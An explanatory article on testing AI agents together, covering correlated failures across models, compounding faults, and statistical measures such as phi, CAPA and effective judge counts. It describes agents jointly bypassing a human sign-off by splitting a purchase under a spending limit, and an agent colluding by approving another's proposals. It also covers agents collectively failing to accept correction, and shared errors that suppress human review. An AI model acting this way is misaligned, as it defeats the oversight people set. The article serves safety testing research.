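# Testing AI agents in the presence of other AI models: correlated failures, compounding faults and guardrails bypassed through interaction

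## What changes when an AI agent is tested alongside other agents?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps with little human help. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, search through documents and place orders. Most safety tests examine one agent on its own. But agents increasingly work alongside other agents. They read files that another agent wrote, hand tasks to each other, or bargain on behalf of different firms. Multi-agent safety testing examines what problems arise when agents interact, and whether tests of each agent alone would have shown any sign of them.

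### Models, agents and single-agent tests

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The loop is plan, act, observe, repeat, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government and that appeared under the name of its AI Safety Institute. The model plans a step, and the software carries it out with a tool such as a browser or payment system, then returns the outcome to the model as new text. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense.

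An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can run hundreds of instances of the same model at once, each with its own task and its own record of what has happened so far. A guardrail is anything people put in place to stop an agent from doing harm, such as refusals the developer trained into the model, written instructions, filters, permissions or a spending limit.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect one another, either directly through messages or indirectly through something they share, such as a folder or calendar.

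In a single-agent test, the tester gives one agent a set of tasks, or plays a user who tries to talk it into something forbidden, and counts how often it fails. Such tests are still necessary, because every larger system is built from single agents, and Reid and colleagues do not regard even the safety of single agents as a solved problem. But these tests leave out what other agents contribute: the messages and files they would feed to this agent, what they would do with its output, and the total effect of all the agents acting at once. In a system-level test, the tester runs the agents together, configured as people will use them, and evaluates the system as a whole.

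### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Testing agents separately and then combining them assumes that safety is compositional, meaning that a group of agents is safe whenever every member is. Being lead-free is compositional, since any collection of lead-free toys is also lead-free.

Safety often does not carry over from individual agents to a group. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". An extension lead that can carry about 3,000 watts shows why. One 2,000-watt heater is safe on it, but two draw 4,000 watts and the lead overheats. A tester who checks the heaters one by one will pass both, however careful the checks, because the danger comes from their combined load.

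*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof based on a small example. There are three capabilities, x, y and f, of which f is forbidden, and one rule, that an agent or group with both x and y can reach f. If one agent has x and another has y, neither can reach f alone, but together they can. This happens because the rule requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, then R(A ∪ B) = R(A) ∪ R(B), where R(A) is everything that an agent with the capabilities A can reach, so two agents that could not reach f separately could not reach it together. A safety review that only maps which single capability leads to which other will therefore miss the problem.

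The counterexample is deliberately minimal, but it shows that a developer who validates components separately and then connects them has no formal guarantee about the combined system. This doesn't mean that failure is likely, and the proof doesn't show how often real agents each have half of what is needed to do something dangerous.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, also conclude that safety is not compositional. They question the premise that each member of a group is safe as well, because no general procedure can establish this. Their argument uses an agent that runs one program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent is unsafe requires predicting whether the first program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves for all programs. If memory and running time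 are limited, the question can be answered in principle, but in the worst case the computation is far too large to carry out. These results apply to procedures that must work for every possible agent, so tests can still provide decent evidence about a particular agent or group.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson points out that a group of agents may have a dangerous capability that no member has, or lack a good property that all its members have. As an example of the latter, he cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction from humans can fail to accept it as a collective. But working as a group does not always make agents more capable. Anderson also reports an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate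 agents did, after adjusting for the amount of text the models processed. Agents may also catch each other's mistakes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves open when interaction amplifies errors and when it dampens them.

### Three questions about a purchasing team

A company might buy its equipment through four agents, each from a different developer. The search agent finds suppliers and collects quotes. The vetting agent checks that the suppliers are genuine, the budget agent checks prices against the budget, and the payment agent pays. Each has done well in its developer's tests.

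Agents' failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose all four agents check every invoice and each misses 5 per cent of forgeries. If the misses were independent, all four would miss the same forgery with probability 0.05⁴, or about six times in a million. If the same forgeries fool every agent, the team misses 5 per cent of them, eight thousand times as many, and three of the four checks add nothing. Testing each agent separately would give the same four scores in both cases. Buying from four developers may help less than the company hopes, because language models often share training data. The risk is clearest in a monoculture, where many agents run on the same or similar models, data or tools.

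Small faults can also compound. The search agent leaves the words "estimate only" off a quote, and the budget agent treats the figure as a firm price. The invoice comes in 8 per cent higher, and the payment agent pays it because its instructions allow a margin of 10 per cent. The next month, the search agent uses the higher spending to judge what the company needs, and orders accordingly. A reviewer would consider any one of these slips minor, but if the cycle adds 8 per cent every month, spending reaches two and a half times its starting level within a year.

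Testing agents together also means checking whether they can jointly get past guardrails. The company wants a human to sign off on any purchase above €10,000, so it gives each agent a limit of €10,000. A machine costs €36,000. Each of the four agents orders a quarter of it for €9,000, and nobody signs. No agent has made a mistake or broken its own rule, and none of them needs to have been built to cheat. The company wanted to control the whole purchase, but its rule only limited what each agent could spend.

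Each of these kinds of failure needs a different test setup. A tester can find correlated failures by giving each agent the same forged invoices separately and comparing the results. Compounding faults appear only after the agents have been connected and have run for a while. To detect agents bypassing a guardrail together, the tester also needs a written rule for the whole team, because each agent's log, read alone, contains no violation.

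### Where the idea comes from

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise all three concerns in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by more than forty researchers and the first technical report of the Cooperative AI Foundation. They observed that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They argued that tests for dangerous capabilities must therefore begin to take other agents into account. Models that testers judge safe individually could together overcome their separate safeguards. Agents with the same training might not fail independently. Minor problems, tolerable in one agent, could grow through feedback between agents, and inspecting any single agent would not make this obvious. They also noted that adversarial testers usually imagine a malicious human user, and seldom another AI agent.

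They acknowledged three obstacles to multi-agent testing. The tests share the problems of single-agent tests, such as models having already seen the test questions in training. Researchers are still working out how the harms would arise, so it is unclear what to test for. Developers may also have to test their models together, which commercial secrecy discourages. For the purchasing team, four rival firms would have to take part in one trial. By August 2026, Anderson could point to only a couple of multi-agent tests in system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models.

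Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. One type is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal still fail to act together. To test this, they trained one model on the American convention for letting an emergency vehicle pass (pull to the right) and another on the Indian one (pull to the left). The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters deliberately created the conflict, the failure rate is not a good estimate of how often this would happen on real roads. The experiment does show that agents can fail to coordinate when each follows a different but sensible rule.

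They use "conflict" for any case where agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. They cite the GovSim benchmark, in which Piatti and colleagues had 15 language models share a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

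Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. After German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed. That software was much simpler than a language model, so it is a precedent more than direct evidence. In the purchasing team, the vetting agent might collude with the search agent by approving whatever it proposes.

This classification is distinct from the questions about coinciding failures, compounding and guardrails. For example, four agents can all miss the same forged invoice whatever their goals are. Hammond and colleagues cover failures caused by incompetence or weakness in a separate list of seven risk factors. One of these, network effects, includes the spread of errors and correlated failures among similar agents.

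### Who is in a position to test

A system-level test requires access to the whole system, which often no single party has. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the minimum level of governance that the interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent. The purchasing team belongs in this tier because one company sets the objectives and permissions of all four agents, even though four developers supplied them. That company can connect them in a trial environment, plant forged invoices and read every log.

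Governance becomes federated when several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, for example a marketplace where a supplier's sales agent negotiates with a company's search agent. Each side governs only its own agents, so neither can test the two together without the other's consent, unless the marketplace operator has the power to require a test.

Open environments have no central authority, and the company's agent may deal with agents whose owner, model and instructions nobody can confirm. The company can still test its agent against stand-ins, but it cannot know how closely they resemble the agents its own will encounter.

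An organisation moves between tiers by choosing where to deploy its agents, regardless of their technical ability, and each tier keeps the risks of the earlier ones. Even the first tier has considerable risks. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues assume that one organisation controls everything, and they still list six ways a group of agents can fail. Errors cascade, messages go astray, and agents built on similar models share the same weaknesses. Agents also conform to each other's mistakes, act on wrong assumptions about what the others know, or pursue individually sensible aims that produce a poor result overall. Most of these failures come from unreliable models and do not require deception.

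### How much evidence there is from real use

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept that errors can spread from agent to agent, and that agents with the same base model or the same tools may fail together. But they add that evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", and say only that the risks may grow as multi-agent systems become more common.

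Few failures have been recorded, partly because there has been little interaction between agents to observe. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found that as of mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents on purpose. When a customer service system had several agents, one typically handed the query to the next, and often only one was active at a time. Coding tools were the main exception, because in them a lead agent assigns subtasks to workers that run in parallel. These findings come from conversations with selected firms, not a survey, but if they are roughly right, we would expect few recorded failures whether or not such systems are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also mention the difficulty of identifying when and how failures in groups of agents occurred.

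Their assessment dates from February 2026, before a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. But that attack grew out of a cybersecurity evaluation, so it adds little evidence about agents in ordinary commercial use.

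## How can a tester measure whether two models fail together?

Because there is so little evidence from deployed systems, testers have to generate their own. To measure correlated failures, they can run two models separately on the same cases and count the cases both get wrong. Dividing that count by the total number of cases gives the joint failure rate, which testers can't calculate from the models' separate scores.

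### From two failure rates to a joint rate

Suppose two vetting agents check the same 1,000 forged invoices, and each misses 50 of them, or 5 per cent. If they failed independently, both would miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent, which is two or three invoices. Suppose they actually both miss 31:

| | Second agent misses | Second agent catches |
|---|---|---|
| First agent misses | 31 | 19 |
| First agent catches | 19 | 931 |

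The phi coefficient, written φ, measures how far such counts are from independence. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two lists in which 1 marks a failure and 0 a success. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same cases. When both models have the same failure rate p,

joint failure rate = p² + φ · p(1 − p).

In the table φ is 0.6, so the joint rate is 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.0475 = 0.031, or 3.1 per cent, about twelve times the rate under independence. When the first agent has missed a forgery, the second misses it 62 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

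Phi is harder to interpret when the two failure rates differ. If one agent misses 5 per cent of forgeries and the other misses 20 per cent, φ cannot exceed 0.46, even if the weaker agent misses everything the stronger one misses. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a preprint on the reliability of connected agents, found that when failure rates differ, the pair with the stronger association can get the lower φ. The odds ratio avoids this problem. In the table, the odds that the second agent misses a forgery are 31 to 19 when the first misses it and 19 to 931 when the first doesn't, so the odds ratio is about 80. If a tester publishes all four counts, readers can compute either measure.

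### Why separately built systems fail on the same cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that two systems don't necessarily fail independently, even if the teams that built them never had any contact. The paper studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output.

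Their theory uses a quantity θ(x), the proportion of a population of programs that fail on input x. We can think of it as the difficulty of x. If someone picks two programs at random and runs them on x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

joint failure rate = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the two models failed independently, their joint failure rate would equal the squared mean. The variance is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

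Suppose two programs each fail half the time, independently, on the same 10 per cent of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 5 per cent of all inputs, but both fail together on 0.10 × 0.5² = 2.5 per cent. That is ten times the 0.25 per cent expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. This can happen even if the programs share no code and no particular mistake.

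The same reasoning applies to two instances of one language model whose answers vary from run to run, with θ(x) now the chance that a single run fails on x. Each run is sampled independently, but both instances are more likely to fail on the same hard cases.

φ also depends on the mix of test cases. In the example, φ is about 0.47. If the tester keeps only the difficult inputs, each program fails on half of them and both fail on a quarter, so φ drops to zero, although the programs haven't changed. A tester should therefore report which cases were used to calculate φ and weight them by how often they occur in use, as Eckhardt and Lee do in their theory.

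Their result is an average over randomly chosen pairs, and a particular pair may have no failures in common. Littlewood and Miller's *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the theory to teams that use different development methods and found that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. With two methods, each input has two difficulties, θ₁ and θ₂, and the covariance between them replaces the variance. If different inputs are hard for each method, the joint failure rate can fall below the product of the two separate rates. Using different methods therefore helps to the extent that it changes which inputs are hard, and two models from different developers may or may not differ in that way.

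Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how this affects majority voting. They had no data on real difficulty, so they assumed a distribution in which programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000. Voting among five versions cut that rate about a hundredfold, compared with more than a hundred thousandfold if failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, rather than the five needed under independence. On inputs where more than half of all programs fail, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

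### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Earlier experiments with N-version programming either assumed that versions fail independently or were not suitable for testing whether they do. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption directly. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from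 those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate P₀, the probability that no program fails on an input, and P₁, the probability that exactly one does, assuming the programs fail independently. The expected number of joint failures is then a million times 1 − P₀ − P₁, or about 126. The observed number was about 100 standard deviations higher.

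About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared at both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake, much as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. They also suggested that testing and compilers remove unusual faults more easily, leaving the common ones. If that is also true of language models, two models that have each passed thorough single-agent tests could have more correlated failures than two untested ones.

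Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph criticized the experiment for years. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed no rigorous development process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They also pointed to their own later experiment at UCLA, in which identical faults were rare.

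Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, much less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments for which failure rates had been published. The newer UCLA study had counted identical faults in the code, but different faults can also cause failures on the same input, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the study had tested whether programs failed independently. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reported an experiment led by Eckhardt at NASA. That experiment used 20 programs and more than 900,000 inputs, and it confirmed their result.

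The critics were right that an experiment with one small program written by students cannot settle the question for all software, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves. But the critics had no experiment to support their claim that a better process would have produced independent failures. Redundancy still helped despite the correlation. In the original experiment, groups of three programs failed on about 0.004 per cent of inputs, about seventeen times less often than single programs.

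*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. As in the original, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, with 429 joint failures against about 115 expected, but voting still helped.

### Failing on the same case and giving the same wrong answer

Joseph also objected to how Knight and Leveson counted failures. He argued that a voting system outputs a wrong result only if the failing versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable result has failed too. Which count to use depends on what happens after a disagreement. If two agents in a purchasing team read two different wrong bank account numbers off an invoice, the mismatch can stop the payment and alert a human. If both read the same wrong number,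 the payment goes through. A flight control system may have no safe way to stop, so any joint failure counts.

To judge whether two models tend to give the same wrong answer, a tester needs to know how often they would do so by chance. If both models answer a four-option question wrongly, and each picks at random from the three wrong options, they agree a third of the time. With ten options, they agree a ninth of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one leaderboard, models agreed 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. That figure is informative only when compared with the rate expected by chance.

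Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure around this baseline. They started from an older one, error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, and then subtracts the agreement expected from their accuracies. That correction matters because two independent models with 90 per cent accuracy already agree in this sense on 82 per cent of cases. But error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. The new measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement or CAPA, does not:

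κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. For each question, the tester multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products, and then averages over questions. If only the chosen answers are available, c_obs is just the share of questions on which the models choose the same option. The agreement expected by chance is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × m,

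where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and m is the average of 1/(k − 1) over questions with k options. The first term covers both models being right, and the second covers both picking the same wrong option. A value of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models with their accuracy would, and 1 is the maximum.

For example, two models might each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right, with both right on 70 and both wrong on 10. Their error consistency is 0.375 whichever wrong answers they give. Their CAPA is 0.42 if they give the same wrong answer on all ten shared failures, and 0.13 if their wrong answers differ on all ten.

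CAPA also simplifies by assuming that independent models spread their wrong answers evenly over the wrong options. Many questions have one particularly tempting wrong option. If that option attracted 80 per cent of wrong answers on a four-option question and the other two attracted 10 per cent each, independent models that were both wrong would agree 66 per cent of the time, not a third. Differences in difficulty between questions also raise the score. In the earlier example, where each system fails half the time on a tenth of cases, CAPA on four-option questions would be about 0.31, even if the models picked their wrong answers at random. A positive value therefore shows that mistakes overlap more than the baseline allows for, but it doesn't show that the models reason alike. Goel and colleagues would like developers to release answers to individual questions along with benchmark scores,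 which would let outsiders calculate such measures without running the models.

### Back-ups and chains

Whether correlation is bad depends on how the agents are connected. Two agents that check the same invoice are back-ups for each other, and the check fails only if both miss the forgery. When one agent reads a price and another uses it to place an order, they form a chain, and one failure is enough to spoil the result. The probability that at least one of two agents fails is the sum of their failure rates minus the joint rate, so whatever raises the joint rate lowers the failure rate of the chain. With a 5 per cent failure rate for each agent:

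| | Independent | φ = 0.6 | Always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-up pair fails (both must fail) | 0.25% | 3.1% | 5% |
| Two-step chain fails (one is enough) | 9.75% | 6.9% | 5% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a developer who multiplies the agents' scores will therefore be too pessimistic about a chain and too optimistic about back-ups. Overestimating back-ups is the dangerous error, because people add a second check to make joint failure rare. Reliability over longer chains is a separate matter, because one agent's error also affects what the next one sees.

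### What holds without assuming independence

Whatever the correlation, the probability that several agents all fail cannot exceed the failure rate of the most reliable one. If each back-up fails 5 per cent of the time, the probability that they all fail is at most 5 per cent, whether there are two or twenty. Without evidence about how their failures overlap, a developer cannot claim any benefit from the extra back-ups.

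For a chain of m agents with success rates s₁ to s_m, the corresponding limits, known as the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, are

max(0, s₁ + … + s_m − (m − 1)) ≤ probability that all succeed ≤ the smallest s.

If four agents each succeed on 95 per cent of cases, all four succeed together on at least 80 per cent, however their failures overlap. This minimum is close to the 81 per cent expected if their failures were independent. If each agent succeeds on only 75 per cent of cases, the minimum falls to zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the bound is uninformative whenever the average success rate of m agents is 1 − 1/m or less.

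A tester can get a more useful bound by measuring how often agents succeed on the same cases, first in pairs and then in threes. A computer then searches all the joint distributions compatible with those measurements, allowing for sampling error, for the lowest probability that every agent succeeds. In one four-stage system, this lower bound was 25 per cent with data on single agents and pairs, and rose to 41 per cent when data on threes was added.

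Testing agents in pairs can miss large differences in how often three agents fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two sets of three agents in which each agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5 per cent of the time. Their figures imply that all three agents fail on 20 per cent of cases in one set and 27 per cent in the other. A tester comparing two agents at a time could not tell these sets apart, so a tester who wants to know how often three back-ups fail together should count the cases where all three fail.

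### How many judges a panel is worth

Developers often use a panel of language models to grade another model's output. If the judges make correlated errors, a common way to discount them is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with r = 0.5 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/r, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth no more than two. The value is realistic: *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 and 0.71 between judges on different datasets, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured 0.39 for a panel of nine, equivalent to 2.2 judges.

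The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent errors has 1/n of the variance of a single error, and correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula is exact for raw errors only when all judges' errors have equal variance. The formula also doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. *SynthAVE* (2026) calculated only about 2.6 effective votes for a panel of 21 judges, yet the panel did better than any one of them. Kohli's panel was no better, or only marginally better, than its best member.

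For safety checks, the formula can greatly underestimate how often judges fail together. Suppose nine judges each miss 5 per cent of forgeries, with r = 0.5. Treating them as 1.8 independent judges gives a joint miss rate of 0.05^1.8, or about 0.5 per cent. But if all nine behave identically on a random half of the cases and independently on the other half, the correlation is still 0.5 and they all miss the same 2.5 per cent of forgeries, five times as many.

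Testers also need to correlate the judges' errors, not just their verdicts. Accurate judges all accept genuine invoices and reject forged ones, so their verdicts are correlated even if their errors aren't. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) addresses the same problem in repeated judgments by one model. It calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers, because otherwise a model's judgments appear highly correlated just because the model is accurate.

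### How many cases a test needs

Detecting a strong correlation takes far fewer cases than showing that joint failures are rare. If two agents each fail 5 per cent of the time, 1,200 cases should produce about three joint failures if the failures are independent and about 37 if φ is 0.6.

Suppose instead that the tester sees no joint failures in the 1,200 cases. If the true rate is q, the chance of this is (1 − q)^1200, which falls to 5 per cent when q is about 0.25 per cent. So the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.25 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives roughly the same limit. To confirm that four agents all miss the same forgery at most six times in a million, the rate independence would imply for the purchasing team, the tester would need nearly half a million forgeries with no joint misses. The calculation assumes that the cases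 are independent draws from those the agents will meet, so a thousand slight variations on one forged invoice don't count as a thousand cases.

Joint failures are harder to measure when the agents are reliable. If either agent in a pair never fails during the test, the correlation φ is undefined. This happened to Ron and colleagues in 615 of the 761 pairs of programs written in different programming languages, even with a million inputs. Testing on harder cases produces more failures to compare, but it also changes φ, so the tester has to reweight the results to match normal use.

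Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when failure rates are extremely low. Aviation practice, for example, allows critical systems no more than about one failure in a billion hours or landings. Demonstrating that rate for landings would take about three billion trials without a failure.

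## Do different AI models fail on the same cases?

Models from different developers make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions far more often than they would by chance. It is much less clear whether they also behave unsafely in the same situations, because few researchers have measured this.

### Shared mistakes on exam questions

Kim and colleagues presented the largest study at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They took most of their data from two leaderboards, public tables that compare many models on the same questions. One belongs to the AI company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, to Stanford University. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

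| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random guessing | 13% | 33% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 7 points | 2 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5 points | 14 points |

The baselines differ because Helm's questions have three wrong options and most of Hugging Face's have nine. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random.

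On the Helm leaderboard, sharing a developer makes a fairly small difference. When two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and a common developer raises this to 62. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 per cent. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer or a base architecture (8 points) matters more than accuracy. But on both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these shared features.

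Models from different companies can also closely resemble each other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who used one to check the other would have missed almost all the errors they shared.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)*, an online copy of the HELM data, includes a question about a state law that requires new candidates to collect extra signatures. None of the 71 models chose the listed answer, D. Five of the six responses shown are B, and they come from models by Anthropic, AI21, Writer and Alibaba. But when every model misses a question, the answer key may be wrong, in which case models that answered correctly would appear to share an error.

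In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, across 1,800 résumé-job pairs. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. Such ratings are subjective, so some of the correlation may reflect the human raters' quirks.

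Goel and colleagues confirmed that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, using CAPA, their measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond chance. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. The overlap rose with accuracy on both sets of questions, and within individual subjects too.

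Better models can fail together less often even when their errors are more strongly correlated, because each model fails less often. Suppose two models each get 40 per cent of cases wrong, with a correlation between their errors of φ = 0.3, and two better models each get 10 per cent wrong, with φ = 0.6. The first pair fails together on 23 per cent of cases and the second on 6 per cent. But the second model is less useful as a check in the better pair, where it is right on 36 per cent of the cases the first gets wrong, compared with 42 per cent in the weaker pair.

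Both studies used models that are now old. The most accurate one in the Helm data is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is uncertain whether the trend has continued.

### Hard questions or similar models?

Models might share mistakes because some questions are hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) tested this explanation using item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts the chance of a correct answer from each model's estimated ability and each question's estimated difficulty. With this adjustment, most of the excess correlation on the two leaderboards disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

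However, the method infers a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models have learned the same falsehood, the method attributes their shared error to the difficulty of the question. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. Those models seemed almost uncorrelated, although they were probably trained in similar ways, and the correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies. The same thing may be happening on a larger scale if all the models on Helm are alike, but Jo and colleagues could not tell whether it was.

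Disagreement among people gives a separate measure of difficulty. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one statement followed from another, using items that 100 people had already labelled. The panel's vote was less accurate than it would have been if the models had erred independently, but difficulty explained only 7 per cent of that gap, or 13.5 per cent when measured on a finer scale. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But the items that people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models, so Kohli's figure could be too low, just as the estimate from item response theory could be too high.

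A company that uses one model to back up another faces the same joint failure rate whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects how the company can lower that rate. Replacing the second model with one trained differently might help if the two models learned the same mistakes, but it won't help much if the cases are hard for any model.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write, defend and test software, describes several ways models from different companies can become alike. Developers train on overlapping public text. They may also start from the same base model or train on another model's output (distillation). They evaluate their models on the same tests, which may leave shared faults in place, as Knight and Leveson suspected happens with ordinary software.

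Researchers have not yet separated these causes. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend among models further trained to follow instructions, which suggests that training methods contribute. Their preliminary analysis also suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to make mistakes more diverse. They compared only models from different developers, which reduced the influence of distillation within a company, but one company's model can still learn from another's output.

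### When one model grades another

When one model grades another, mistakes they share raise the graded model's score. Suppose the grader gets 80 of 100 questions right, the second model gets 70 right, and both are right on 66. They are both wrong on 16, and on ten of those they give the same answer. If the grader accepts only answers that match its own, it will accept 66 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, giving the second model a score of 76 per cent instead of 70. A perfect model would score only 80 per cent, because the grader would reject its correct answers to the 20 questions the grader got wrong.

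Kim and colleagues found that, on HELM, each model used as a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend checking each combination of grader and model against questions with known answers.

Goel and colleagues studied grading more directly by having nine models grade written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Graders tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models both resemble accurate graders and deserve high scores. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 per cent of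 those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the small Qwen model).

These are correlations, so they don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem. The correlations still give testers good reason to do more than stop a model from grading itself, because an agent that reviews another agent's work may approve mistakes it would have made too.

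### When agreement switches off human review

Some systems call in a human only when the agents disagree, so if the agents make the same error, no human gets the chance to catch it. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in a system with three agents. Two sort network traffic by how dangerous it looks, and the third compares their verdicts and decides which cases to send to a human. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite the study as a direct measurement of correlated failure.

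On 82,332 records, the two sorting agents were wrong 19.3 and 19.7 per cent of the time. Both were wrong on 13.4 per cent of records, 3.53 times the 3.8 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.612. Of the whole system's 17,000 errors, 57.2 per cent occurred when the two agents agreed.

The most dangerous errors are underestimates of a threat, and 90.6 per cent of the remaining ones occurred when the agents agreed. That share is high partly because another safeguard made the system adopt the more severe verdict when the agents disagreed, which eliminated most of the underestimates that disagreement could reveal.

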